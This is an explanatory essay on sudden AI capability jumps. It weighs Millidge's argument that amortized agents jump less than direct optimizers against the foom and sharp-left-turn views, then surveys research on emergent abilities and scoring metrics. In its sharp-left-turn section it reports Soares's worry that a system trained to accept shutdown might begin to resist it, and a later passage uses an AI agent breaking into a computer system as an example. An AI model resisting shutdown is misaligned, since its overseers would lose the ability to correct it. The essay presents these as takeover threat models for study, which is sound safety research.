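# Sudden capability jumps in AI systems, and whether amortized agents are less prone to them than direct optimizers

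## What a capability jump is, and how amortized and direct optimization work

Many improvements from one AI system to the next follow trends regular enough for developers to plan around. A capability jump is a gain much larger than the earlier trend predicts, over a small step along a stated axis. Developers test the systems they have and then build stronger ones, and the old test results are still a fair guide if the next system is only slightly more capable. Jumps matter for safety because they may make those results a poor guide to the new system.

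How a system arrives at its answers may affect how prone it is to sudden capability jumps. A direct optimizer searches for the best answer each time it is given a problem, as a chess engine does when it works through possible continuations. An amortized agent instead evaluates a function it learned earlier from many examples or rewarded attempts. In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (2022), Beren Millidge applied this distinction from statistics to AI safety and argued that amortized agents are much less likely to show sudden jumps from very little data.

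### What counts as a jump

A claim that a system has jumped is incomplete until it names an axis. The usual candidates are model scale (the number of adjustable parameters in a network), the number of training steps, the amount of training data, test-time compute (the computation that a finished system spends on a question) and calendar time. The same history can look abrupt on one of these and smooth on another. Take an invented laboratory that trains one model a year and sets each the same exam:

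| Year | Training compute (first model = 1) | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20 |
| 2 | 10 | 30 |
| 3 | 100 | 40 |
| 4 | 1,000,000 | 80 |
| 5 | 1,000,000 | 90 |

Anybody who followed the scores by year expected about 50 in year 4 and saw 80. The score doesn't jump when plotted against compute, because each tenfold increase in compute has added ten points since the start, and the laboratory made four tenfold increases at once in year 4. In year 5, the engineers hold compute fixed and improve the training method a little every week. The score then rises steadily at the earlier rate of ten points a year, but a plot against compute shows a vertical line.

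Jan Kulveit (2022), in *Continuity Assumptions*, distinguishes continuity in real time from continuity in learning time. He gives the example of AlphaGo and AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing programs, whose rise looks much less sudden when plotted against effort spent on learning instead of calendar time. Calendar time is the more relevant measure for governments, which have to react in it, while engineers in charge of a training run can measure progress in learning time and can stop the run.

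Kulveit also distinguishes a true step, with nothing between the low level and the high one, from a very steep slope. On a slope, intermediate systems exist, and he thinks this gives developers a chance to notice the curve steepening and halt. A reader of the post objected that if a new algorithm took a system from preschool level to superintelligence in twenty-four hours, the change would be continuous by Kulveit's standard, but the continuity would seem to help nobody. Kulveit replied that the developers would still be choosing to train past human level, and that with sensible oversight they should notice and stop. That reply works only if somebody is measuring during those hours, because a steep slope that falls entirely between two measurements is in practice a jump.

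Another reader reported that the AI safety researchers Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky expect people to be able to fit some smooth curve to AI progress after the fact, but doubt that anyone can identify the important curve in advance. Kulveit replied that he could equally expect some curves to show jumps, mostly on dimensions that no one really cares about. Both remarks are reasons to specify the axis and the trend before the new result comes in.

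### Two ways to compute an answer

Write x for the problem at hand, y for a candidate answer, and L(x, y) for a number that measures how bad the answer is. A direct optimizer computes

g(x) = argmin over y of L(x, y)

where "argmin over y" means the y that makes L smallest. The program does this afresh for every x and carries nothing over from the last problem. It can seldom check every y, so in practice it returns the best one it found in the time allowed.

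An amortized agent computes

g(x) = f_φ(x)

where φ stands for the parameters of a function, typically the weights of a neural network, and φ is already in place when the question arrives. Training chose it, by looking for the φ that makes f_φ(x) agree as closely as possible, on average, with the known good answers in a dataset of pairs (x, y). So an argmin is still involved, but it ranges over φ and it runs once, beforehand, for all the problems together. (Millidge wrote his own formulas for a special case from statistics; this plainer pair is close to one that a reader proposed beneath his post.)

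*Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Brandon Amos, 2022) describes two ways of fitting the function. A developer can train it to reproduce known solutions, or can adjust φ so that the function's outputs score well on L, which doesn't require known solutions. Amos also points out that if the "dataset" contains a single problem and the function simply outputs its own parameters, training it by gradient descent (repeated small steps downhill on L) is the same as solving that problem by gradient descent. Amortization is different because many problems share one φ.

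The word "amortized" comes from accounting, where amortizing a cost means spreading it out, and it entered machine learning through statistical inference. A statistician who observes some data often wants a probability distribution over its hidden causes, but calculating that distribution exactly is usually infeasible. Variational inference instead uses optimization to find the closest match within a family of simple distributions. The classical version repeats this optimization for each observation, while the amortized version trains one function that takes in an observation and outputs the distribution.

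Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman (2013), in *Learning Stochastic Inverses*, were early to use the term "amortized" for algorithms that do computation up front so that they can answer later queries quickly. They were partly motivated by psychology, since people recognize words and objects within a few hundred milliseconds, far too fast for a long calculation. In one experiment on a network of 120 variables, large learned shortcuts did worse than a standard sampling method when training data were scarce, but sped that method up as the data accumulated.

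Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, tested whether people also reuse earlier inferences. They called ordinary inference algorithms memoryless, because answering the same query twice takes as much computation as answering two different ones. Their 146 subjects judged whether officers in a military hierarchy would defect. When an easier question came before a harder one that contained it, the two answers were modestly correlated (0.28). The correlation disappeared when the order was reversed. In a second experiment, people also answered the harder question faster when the easier one had come first.

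Amortized optimization can be much faster than direct optimization. Amos compares the two on images of handwritten digits, using a variational autoencoder, a standard model in which an amortized network does the inference. Solving a batch of 1,024 inference problems from scratch took 8 seconds, while the trained network produced answers of the same quality in 0.4 milliseconds, about 20,000 times faster. But training the network also takes computation. If a search takes 900 units of computation, a learned answer takes 100, and training takes a million, the savings make up for the training after 1,250 questions, so a user with only a dozen questions should search.

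Amortization can also reduce accuracy, because a single function used for all cases usually fits each one a little worse than a separate optimization would. *Meta-Amortized Variational Inference and Learning* (2019) calls this loss the amortization gap.

### A maze solved both ways

Here is a maze of nine rooms, with lines for doors and the exit in room 9.

```
1 - 2 - 3
|   |
4   5 - 6
|
7 - 8 - 9
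```

The problem x is the floor plan and a starting room, y is a route, and L is its number of moves, or infinity if the route does not reach the exit.

A direct optimizer looking for a route from room 1 to room 9 searches outward from room 1. One move reaches rooms 2 and 4, two moves reach 3, 5 and 7, three reach 6 and 8, and four reach 9. Tracing back gives the route 1, 4, 7, 8, 9. The program checked all nine rooms to find a path through five of them, and it will repeat the search the next time it needs the route. If it had been limited to searching three moves ahead, it would have found no route.

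In the amortized version, someone runs the searches in advance and records the best next move from each room: from 1 go to 4, from 2 to 1, from 3 to 2, from 4 to 7, from 5 to 2, from 6 to 5, from 7 to 8, and from 8 to 9. These eight entries are the whole learned function. A walker in room 1 looks up four of them to get out. The route is the same as before, so an observer who saw only this trip could not tell which method the walker used.

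If a new door connects rooms 6 and 9, a search needs only the updated floor plan to find the one-move route from room 6 to the exit. The learned function still sends the walker back through rooms 5, 2, 1, 4, 7 and 8, a seven-move route, until someone retrains it. An amortized agent that took the floor plan as an input and learned from thousands of mazes might well use the new door. How reliably it did so would depend on how similar the training mazes were to this one.

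Amos points out that training on known solutions can fail when a problem has several, and the new door creates such a case. Room 1 now has two shortest routes, one that starts by going right and one that starts by going down. Suppose the function outputs a direction as an angle, and training minimizes the squared error. If half the examples go right and half go down, the output with the lowest error is a diagonal, which leads into the corner of the room.

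Mazes are easy to search because the program can cross off rooms it has visited. In a game where positions seldom repeat, the number of possible continuations multiplies with every move. With three options per move, there are about 3.5 billion ways to play the next twenty moves.

### Where familiar systems belong

Monte Carlo tree search, which many game programs use, is direct because it builds a tree of possible moves from the current position while making each decision, then picks the most promising move. Model-free reinforcement learning is amortized because the agent learns from rewarded attempts which action to take in each state, or how valuable each action is, and afterwards just applies what it learned. In *Reinforcement Learning as Iterative and Amortised Inference*, Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020) classified the standard algorithms this way, using "iterative" for direct, and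 found that model-based planning was generally iterative and model-free learning generally amortized. They also separated methods that choose a single action from methods that choose a whole plan. None of the algorithms they classified used amortization to choose whole plans. In the maze, such a method would be a function that outputs the complete route in one go.

A language model is amortized in its basic operation. One pass through the network turns the text so far into probabilities for the next token, a word or piece of a word. But the same model can be part of a direct optimizer. A reader of Millidge's post gave an example with a language model and a reward model, a second network that scores the language model's answers. A developer can generate many answers to each question and keep the one with the highest score, which is direct optimization and takes a lot of computation for every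 question. Or the developer can train the language model on those scores until a single answer is usually good, which is amortized optimization. Both methods have the same objective, but the second does the optimization during training instead of when answering each question.

Hybrid systems combine amortized and direct optimization. In AlphaZero, a learned network suggests moves and evaluates positions, and a tree search uses its outputs to choose a move. Amos calls models "semi-amortized" if they still use the objective while computing an answer. A typical one learns to make a good starting guess, then improves it with a few steps of gradient descent on the problem at hand.

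### Loss and scaling laws

For a learned function, the trend from which a jump would depart is often a scaling law, a fitted formula that relates performance to model size, data or compute. The usual measure of performance is the loss, the average prediction error that training reduces. A language model's loss on one token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and averaging over a long text gives the loss of the model. Many scaling laws have the form of a power law:

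loss(C) = E + A / C^α

C is the compute spent on training. E is a floor that no amount of compute removes, since text is partly unpredictable. A and α are constants that researchers fit to a series of smaller models.

As an illustration with invented values, suppose E is 1.5, A is 2 and α is 0.1, with C measured in multiples of the smallest run's compute. The smallest model has a loss of 3.50, and successive tenfold increases in compute lower it to 3.09, 2.76, 2.50 and 2.30. The smallest model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 3 percent, and the largest about 10 percent. Each tenfold increase removes about a fifth of the remaining loss above E, so the gains shrink steadily. Halving the loss above E takes 1,024 times the compute.

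If the largest of these models had a loss of 1.9, where the formula gives 2.30, that would be a jump in loss along the compute axis. But the loss is an average over all tokens, and a single skill such as long multiplication contributes very little to it. Test scores on such a skill can therefore rise sharply from one model to the next while the loss stays on its curve. Researchers call skills that appear this way "emergent abilities".

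## Why amortized agents were expected to jump less

The jumps that first worried AI safety researchers were much larger than a sharp rise in a model's score on long multiplication. Researchers imagined a system going from unimpressive to better than humans at nearly everything within months, or even days. Millidge was thinking of this scenario when he argued that amortized agents would behave differently.

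### The case for a large jump

The best-known account of a sudden capability jump is Eliezer Yudkowsky's. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who agrees with much of it, summarizes it in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). In this account, a small team with very little compute builds a system that can improve its own design. Each improvement makes the system better at AI research, so it can improve itself further, and within days, weeks or perhaps months it far exceeds human ability. Millidge takes this system to be a direct optimizer of unbounded power. That would explain the jump, because a program that searches for the best plan can find plans unlike any it has produced before, possibly including a redesign of itself.

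In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky also gives a reason to expect jumps from systems that learn. Byrnes quotes it in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), a review of the debate. Questions about how the world works have something like a single set of right answers. A system with a false belief makes wrong predictions, and training corrects whatever produced them. Training on many unrelated tasks therefore pushes a system towards the same general ability to figure things out. Its goals get no such correction, because many different goals can produce the same good behaviour on the training cases.

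In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares describes a "sharp left turn", in which some team's AI generalizes far enough beyond its training to master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology. He expects this to happen at some point. The AI would probably need no training on its most impressive feats, just as nobody bred humans for rocket engineering before the moon landing. Soares compares good reasoning to a well that a system slides into once training has pushed it far enough. He sees nothing similar that pulls its goals into place, so a system trained to accept shutdown might begin to resist it. He adds that this doesn't require recursive self-improvement, since humans left other animals far behind without being able to redesign their own brains.

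Humans are also Soares's main evidence. Natural selection worked continuously, yet one new species put a sharp kink in measures such as airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity. But people with brains much like ours lived for tens of thousands of years before anybody built an aircraft, so accumulated culture was presumably a large part of the cause. Soares mentions this objection but doesn't argue it further there. Quintin Pope, another participant in the debate, builds on it. According to Byrnes's review, Pope thinks humans pulled ahead because they pass on ideas far faster than other animals do. Language models already take in ideas that way, so he sees no reason to expect a second such kink. Byrnes answers that somebody also has to pick out the good ideas and keep building on them, and that an AI able to do all of this by itself could go far beyond existing human knowledge.

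Byrnes expects the jump to come from a new kind of system. He thinks the human cortex runs a fairly simple learning algorithm that nobody has yet worked out. He guesses that whoever finds it could train a human-level system from scratch on something like one consumer gaming chip. He expects that getting from the first even slightly impressive results to superintelligence would take zero to thirty person-years of research and at most about two years of calendar time, and that it might happen within a single training run.

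His reason for such a short interval is the difference between imitating and learning from scratch. Imitating human text brings a language model to a useful level quickly, but progress naturally levels off at what humans already know. A brain-like system would have to reach human understanding by itself, as AlphaZero did in its games, and by then most of the difficult research would be over. AlphaZero needed very little extra work to go from the level of a skilled human to far above it.

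Byrnes considers an objection in the style of Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects a more gradual rise. Developers could use speed, scale and copying to make up for a weak algorithm. They would then use up those advantages reaching human level and have none left for a jump beyond it. Byrnes replies that for this to happen, some ingredient would still have to arrive slowly, and he can't see which. The challenge is fair, but his failure to think of a bottleneck is only weak evidence that none exists. Readers of *Foom & Doom 1* also doubted that the brain's algorithm is so simple. One noted that several quite different network designs now match the transformer, the design behind most language models, without clearly beating it, which suggests that most gains come from scale. Another replied that all these designs may share a limitation.

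By early 2026, Byrnes had changed his position a little. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on His Mainline Takeoff* (2026), he withdrew his earlier prediction that language models would "plateau", since they can keep improving in some directions. He also admitted that he would probably have expected them to be less capable by then. He still held that language models get their power mainly from imitation, whereas brains get theirs from reinforcement learning and model-based planning.

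Byrnes and Millidge disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both think a system that imitates a fixed body of human work will stay fairly close to that work. Byrnes fears a different kind of system, one that plans ahead and learns from its own attempts. Soares's view is harder to reconcile with Millidge's, because Soares expects training itself to produce a system that suddenly generalizes very far.

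### Millidge's argument

Millidge's reasoning in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. Compute is the main limit on a direct optimizer. With enough of it, the optimizer's behaviour can depart arbitrarily far from its past behaviour.
2. An amortized agent's abilities depend on its training data and on how its learned function generalizes. Current neural networks almost certainly don't generalize accurately to problems arbitrarily far from their data.
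3. Extra compute only gives an amortized agent a closer fit to the solutions in its data.
4. The fit improves along a power law, so the returns on extra compute and data diminish sharply.
5. Sudden jumps from very little data are therefore much less likely in amortized agents.

He illustrates the contrast with chess. A tree search can play arbitrarily well given only the rules and a very large amount of compute, while an amortized player would have to see millions of games.

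Millidge cautiously concludes that "it seems likely" people will be "much less likely to see sudden capability jumps with very little data" if their AI systems are amortized, and that such systems are "likely much safer overall". This claim compares amortized agents with direct optimizers and doesn't rule out jumps in either. It also covers only jumps that need very little data, so it could still be true if an amortized agent's abilities shot up after a developer gave it a hundred times as much data.

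*Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"* (2023), by the pseudonymous writer DragonGod, places direct optimizers and amortized agents at the ends of a spectrum, with most sophisticated systems somewhere between. DragonGod adds that direct optimization works well in simple domains, where the rules are fixed, the options are few and nothing is hidden, but becomes unwieldy in rich ones such as the physical world. This condition matters for the first premise.

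### How far search can depart from the past

The claim about direct optimizers is plainly true if compute is unlimited, but it is less clear with a realistic budget, because search also has diminishing returns when measured by depth. In a game with three options per move, looking one move further ahead triples the work, so ten times the compute adds only about two moves of lookahead.

Whether a direct optimizer's capability jumps depends on how much searching one move deeper helps. In the nine-room maze, searching four moves deep instead of three turned complete failure into complete success. In the middle of a chess game, searching one move deeper might only improve the position slightly.

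In a reply to a reader, Millidge said planning works better when actions are discrete, when their effects are known and not too random, and when the planner can reject a bad sequence of actions early, as a chess player often can. Elsewhere, small errors in the planner's model of the world compound until its long-range forecasts contain almost no information. Engineers deal with this by replanning at every step with the latest observations. These conditions weaken his contrast between amortized agents and direct optimizers, because they limit the most dramatic departures from past behaviour to settings where the planner has an accurate model.

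### What limits a learned function

Millidge illustrates the limit on amortized agents with the example of asking a language model for a textbook from 2100 that explains how to solve the alignment problem, the problem of giving AI systems the goals their developers intend. A model that fits the text of 2022 perfectly will produce what people in 2022 would imagine such a book to contain. The real book has no probability in the distribution of that text, so a better fit brings the model no closer to producing it. The model might produce a correct solution by accident if it generalizes wrongly, but that should eventually become less likely as the fit improves.

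One reader thought that this proved too little, because anything can be phrased as modelling a distribution, including the behaviour of a dangerous agent. If somebody had a dataset that showed exactly how a superintelligence should solve alignment, a model could copy it. The reader thought Millidge had mistaken the way current networks happen to generalize for a property of machine learning itself. Another reader answered that the restriction must exclude something, since it rules out the textbook.

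Both readers seem to be right. The restriction means little until the dataset is fixed. It does constrain a model of human text, though perhaps less than it sounds. Suppose that 40 percent of chess players find the best move in some position and the other 60 percent split evenly among six worse ones. A model that fits this distribution perfectly, and always plays the most probable move, will find the best move every time. It outplays the average contributor to its data using only moves that people in the data made.

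In model-free reinforcement learning, the agent learns from its own rewarded attempts. How widely those attempts vary depends on how the agent explores, and they aren't limited to a dataset of human solutions.

### Compute that makes data

This weakens the premise that more compute only improves an amortized agent's fit to its dataset. Millidge supports that premise by imagining unlimited compute. A direct optimizer would then find the best solution to its problem, while an amortized one would find the best possible description of its dataset. If the dataset contained little dangerous behaviour, more compute would make the amortized agent safer.

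A reader objected that in reinforcement learning, developers instead use compute mostly to give the agent more experience. Unlimited compute would then mean an unlimited dataset, containing every outcome that the agent's exploration didn't exclude, including harmful ones. Predicting the trained agent's behaviour would require inspecting and pruning that dataset, which the reader suspected would take as much work as pruning a direct optimizer's plans.

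The objection looks decisive wherever a program can score attempts automatically. In chess, the rules determine who has won. In mathematics, a program called a proof assistant can check formal proofs step by step, and a developer can train a model on the proofs that pass. Byrnes cites both as ways to improve a system without new outside data. He also quotes Pope's general condition for this kind of learning, that the system must be better at telling its good outputs from its bad ones than at producing good ones. DragonGod points out another route in hybrid systems, where direct optimization can produce better solutions for an amortized function to learn from.

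Some of Millidge's conclusion still holds, because an agent that plays ten million games against itself has learned from a lot of data, even if no human supplied any of it. But a laboratory with enough computers might generate those games in days. The agent's progress could then look gradual when plotted against games played and sudden when plotted against calendar time. The second plot is the one that matters to people who worry about having time to react, and Millidge's wording leaves open whether it would show a jump.

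### What a power law covers

Millidge considers it highly likely that all amortized optimizers follow the same power-law scaling as current generative models. He infers that developers could, at least in theory, precisely characterize how an amortized agent will behave on unfamiliar inputs before deploying it, and that the agent would probably behave much as it had before.

A reader pointed out a gap in the inference by asking why scaling laws measured on familiar inputs should predict errors on unfamiliar ones. The reader agreed that such errors should shrink as models grow. But nobody can list all the unfamiliar datasets a model might meet, so it is hard to say how fast the errors will shrink.

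A formula that fits closely on one range can be far off outside it. For x between 0 and 0.5, the expression x − x³/6 stays within 0.0003 of the sine of x. At x = 5, the expression gives about −15.8, while the sine is about −0.96. Testing only on the small range would not have revealed this error, and a closer fit there would not by itself have fixed it. Neural networks often generalize well beyond their examples, and Millidge said in the replies that they do so when the data are plentiful and reasonably representative. But that is an observation about networks, and a scaling law for the loss doesn't imply it.

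Power laws can also change when the learning method does. Byrnes notes that scaling measurements from 2020 gave different curves for transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network. He expects a new learning algorithm to have its own curve, which would make today's curves irrelevant to it. Capabilities could jump suddenly when developers switch from one algorithm to another, even if progress along each curve were smooth.

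One reply offers evidence that the two kinds of optimization scale differently. When a developer optimizes too hard against an imperfect reward model, the answers score well but are actually worse. The reply said experiments had found that this effect follows one formula when the developer samples many answers and keeps the best, and another when the developer trains an AI model on the rewards. It limited this claim to familiar inputs. The evidence supports Millidge's view that the distinction matters, but it doesn't show which method is more likely to produce a sudden gain in ability.

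### Search built around a model

Even if every premise about amortized agents were true, people could still use one as a part in a direct optimizer. One reader gave the example of AutoGPT, an early program that called a language model repeatedly to pursue a goal. Another sketched a more thorough design, in which a planner prompts a language model to suggest a few strategies and predict how each would turn out, then scores the predictions against the goal and picks the best strategy. The planner repeats this process to choose tactics for carrying out the strategy, and again to choose individual moves.

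A planner that searches over five sensible strategies proposed by a language model avoids the unmanageable number of combinations that comes from considering every small physical action. Each call to the model is amortized, but the whole system still chooses what to do by searching for what scores best. If better proposals or more compute suddenly made the search more effective, nobody could have predicted the jump from the language model's smooth loss curve.

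Millidge expects something similar. He thinks "a primarily amortized hybrid architecture is most likely", because amortization saves so much computation and humans appear to work this way too. People act mostly on habit and switch to deliberate planning when a task is new and important. He described himself as "highly uncertain" about the forecast, and told a reader that nobody yet had a good model of how best to divide a fixed amount of compute between amortized and direct optimization. The argument's conclusion is about amortized agents, so how much it applies to the mostly amortized system he expects depends on how much of that system's ability comes from search.

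Millidge also concedes that amortized agents carry risks, the main one being that they generalize wrongly and give too much probability to dangerous behaviour. He regards a language model's step-by-step reasoning as a very basic form of planning, and he allows that training might produce learned search inside a network, in which case people could overestimate the network's safety. One reader complained that Millidge had put the possibility of learned search in a postscript, when it mattered enough to the argument to belong in the main text. The complaint is fair, because if amortized training often produced direct optimizers, we could infer little about how prone a system was to jumps from how its developer had trained it.

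### Three claims to test

The replies most weaken the argument's inference from a smooth average loss to predictable behaviour everywhere, and its assumption that the dataset is fixed. They don't settle how real systems behave, which would require a testable version of the argument.

One claim is that amortized learning is smooth, so an agent's abilities improve gradually as its data, size or training time increases. Skills that stay flat for most of a training run and then rise sharply would count against this claim, even if the average loss fell steadily.

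The argument also depends on modest increases in test-time compute sometimes bringing much larger gains than earlier increases of the same size did. If each doubling of search adds about the same amount of playing strength, direct optimizers are more predictable than Millidge suggests, and amortized agents have less of an advantage.

Finally, an amortized agent should not make large gains from little data. A network that became far better at some task after a few hundred examples would be an apparent counterexample. Whether it was a real one would depend on whether the data from its earlier training also counts, since a few hundred examples may only bring out an ability that the network had already acquired from billions of words.

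## Why test scores can jump while the loss falls smoothly

A language model that answers directly is an amortized agent, and its average loss falls along a power law as developers add compute. If individual skills improved just as steadily, a developer could predict the next model's abilities from the last few models' scores. In 2022, researchers gathered dozens of cases in which such predictions would have failed.

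### Scores that stayed flat and then rose

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent "if it is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". They said this meant that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models. When they plotted scores against training compute, the scores for an emergent ability stayed at the level of random guessing and then rose well above it.

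They took most of their cases from published results. In the main set, researchers had given each model a few worked examples in its prompt and then a new question, with no further training. Here are four of the thresholds they listed:

| Test | Model family | Size at which scores rose above chance | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion parameters | 2.3 × 10²² |
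| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| TruthfulQA, questions that invite false answers | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context, judging whether a word means the same in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

GPT-3 models scored close to zero on the arithmetic test across several orders of magnitude of compute before their scores rose. The smaller Gopher models did no better than chance on TruthfulQA, while the largest scored more than 20 percentage points above chance.

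Test scores that stay flat as models grow can still rise later, as happened on the Word in Context test. The largest GPT-3 model failed it, and GPT-3's developers suspected the architecture or training objective and suggested trying a different design at a similar size. Google's later model, PaLM, had the same basic design as GPT-3. Its 540-billion-parameter version, trained with roughly ten times the compute of the 62-billion-parameter one, scored clearly above chance.

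Wei and colleagues didn't consider these thresholds fixed, since better training data could lower them. They also checked the loss on six of the emergent tasks in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. The loss on the correct answers was already improving among small models whose scores were still near chance, so these models were getting better in a way the scores didn't show. But they cautioned that this didn't explain why the scores rose when they did, or let anyone predict where the rise would come.

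These models date from 2020 to 2022, and current ones have long since passed the thresholds in the table. The results are still evidence about how abilities grow. They don't contradict Millidge's narrow claim about jumps from very little data, because each rise came with an enormous increase in compute. But they count against assuming that skills improve steadily whenever the average loss falls steadily.

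### What an all-or-nothing score does to a smooth curve

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that the jumps came mostly from researchers' choice of metric. They pointed out that the claim of emergence combines two properties, sharpness and unpredictability. Each needs its own evidence, because a rise can be sharp without being unpredictable, or the reverse.

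Their explanation starts from a smooth loss on each token of the answer:

loss(N) = (N / c)^α

p(N) = exp(−loss(N))

exact match(N) ≈ p(N)^k

N is the number of parameters, c and α are constants with α < 0, p is the probability that the model gets a given token right, and k is the number of tokens in the answer. An exact-match score is 1 for a fully correct answer and 0 otherwise. The last line assumes that errors on different tokens are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that this isn't true, but found that the approximation reproduced the general shape of the published curves.

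For an answer of ten tokens, the arithmetic looks like this:

| Probability of getting each token right | Average number of wrong tokens | Exact-match score (p¹⁰) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

On a ten-token answer, raising per-token accuracy from 0.5 to 0.8 removes three wrong tokens on average but adds only 11 points to the exact-match score. Raising it from 0.8 to 0.95 removes another one and a half and adds 49 points. The exact-match score therefore jumps late, even though the number of wrong tokens falls steadily.

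A small test makes the early part look even flatter. A model with p = 0.5 gets about one answer in a thousand completely right, so on a test of 100 questions it will score zero about nine times in ten. Researchers might then conclude that it lacks the ability.

The formula explains a long flat stretch better than it explains a sudden rise. Suppose the smallest model has p = 0.5 and every tenfold increase in size halves the loss. Exact match on ten tokens then goes from 0.001 to 0.03, 0.18, 0.42 and 0.65, so no tenfold step adds more than about 24 points. A longer answer shifts this curve towards larger models but doesn't make it steeper on a logarithmic scale of model size. The curve looks like a step only if the loss on the task falls faster than this or the models are further apart in size. The GPT-3 models that Schaeffer and colleagues could query had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion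 and 175 billion parameters, so the last two differed by a factor of 26.

They tested the explanation on these models with two tasks, multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. Exact-match accuracy showed the familiar late rise when the answers were four or five digits long. They then counted how many tokens they would have to insert, delete or replace to correct each of the same outputs. By that measure, the models improved smoothly with size. A larger set of test questions showed that even the smallest model's exact-match accuracy was above chance. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^k implies.

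For models that couldn't be queried, "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" used published BIG-Bench results. Emergent abilities appeared under at most 5 of the 39 metrics that the tests' creators preferred. In a list that other researchers had annotated by hand, exact match and multiple-choice grade accounted for more than 92 percent of the cases. Multiple-choice grade is 1 if the model puts its highest probability on the right option and 0 otherwise. The 92 percent is hard to interpret without knowing how many BIG-Bench tasks use these two metrics, since very common metrics would account for most of the cases anyway.

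Jumps in multiple-choice scores need a different explanation from jumps in scores on long answers. A tiny change in a model's probabilities can flip the grade on one question, but the average over many questions would still rise gradually if they flipped at different model sizes. Schaeffer and colleagues rescored Google's LaMDA models with the Brier score, the squared error of the probabilities that a model assigns to the options, and LaMDA's sudden gains disappeared. They also produced seemingly emergent abilities in image-processing networks just by choosing suitable metrics.

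In Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage*, Schaeffer said that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the work had fully ruled out emergence. The arithmetic results are convincing evidence that sharpness depends on the metric, because the same outputs looked abrupt under one metric and gradual under another. They are weaker evidence that performance can be predicted, because Schaeffer and colleagues drew the smooth curves after seeing the large models' outputs rather than forecasting them beforehand.

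### Thresholds that survive a change of metric

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, changed the horizontal axis instead, plotting scores on 12 tests against each model's training loss. They trained more than 30 models from scratch, ranging from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, with the same mixture of English and Chinese text, the same architecture and the same way of dividing text into tokens. The plots also included scores from partly trained versions of the larger models.

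Models with the same loss had about the same scores, whether they were small and trained for a long time or larger and trained more briefly. On eight of the tests, scores improved steadily from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to climb. These four were MMLU, the Chinese exam collection C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

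To test whether the metric was responsible for the jump, Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures. The average probability that the models gave to the correct option turned upwards at the same threshold. The Brier score, for which lower is better, had already been improving before the threshold, as one would expect if the metric explained the whole jump. But Du and colleagues noted that this early improvement needn't reflect any knowledge of the answers. On a question with four options, a model that can't tell which option is correct scores 0.75 if it spreads its probability evenly, and averages 1.5 if it puts all its probability on a random option. It can therefore halve its score just by becoming less confident. Before the threshold, Du and colleagues' models did no better than 0.75. Some of LaMDA's smooth improvement could have the same cause.

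They proposed a new definition, under which an ability is emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. In symbols, a test score (with guessing set to zero) is

score(loss) = 0 if loss ≥ η, and f(loss) if loss < η

where η is the threshold and f rises as the loss falls. This can produce a late jump along the compute axis even though the loss follows a perfect power law. Take the invented scaling law from earlier, in which the fourth of five models had a loss of 2.50 and the fifth 2.30. If some skill has a threshold of 2.4, the first four models will score no better than chance and the fifth will score above it. The formula puts the turning point at about 2,900 times the smallest run's compute. A developer could calculate this in advance if they knew the threshold, but the scores of the first four models contain no sign of it.

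Du and colleagues found that scores began to rise gradually, rather than jumping, once the loss fell below 2.2. Their result is less reassuring about predictability, because extrapolating from models with a loss above 2.2 gives the wrong answer even under continuous metrics. They checked those metrics only on the two multiple-choice exams, not on the mathematics problems. The 2.2 threshold also depends on their data and tokens, so other developers can't look for the same number in their own models.

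Other researchers have found similar bends. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, scored models by a continuous measure based on probabilities and still saw emergence on MMLU and on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, evaluated 56 models and found that, with a continuous score, performance on questions in Persian improved smoothly but performance on MMLU and arithmetic still turned sharply upwards. So the metric accounts for some emergent abilities but not others. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes their suddenness as contested.

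### When only a complete answer counts

Snell and colleagues also object that people who use a model, or worry about it, may care about something that really is all or nothing. A program with one wrong line may not run. Suppose an AI agent must complete ten steps to break into a computer system, and any failed step ends the attempt. If its reliability on each step rises from 0.8 to 0.95, its success rate rises from 11 to 60 percent. The exact-match score is the relevant one for the system's owner, so it would be odd to call this change a mirage just because the agent's reliability on each step rose gradually.

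Schaeffer and colleagues' arithmetic still helps with prediction here, since someone who tracked reliability on single steps could see the change coming. But the forecast would have to be precise. If the forecaster expects a reliability of 0.95 and the true value is between 0.93 and 0.97, the success rate on a ten-step task could be anywhere from 48 to 74 percent. Longer tasks require even more precision. On a task of 100 steps, a reliability of 0.98 gives a success rate of 13 percent, and 0.99 gives 37 percent.

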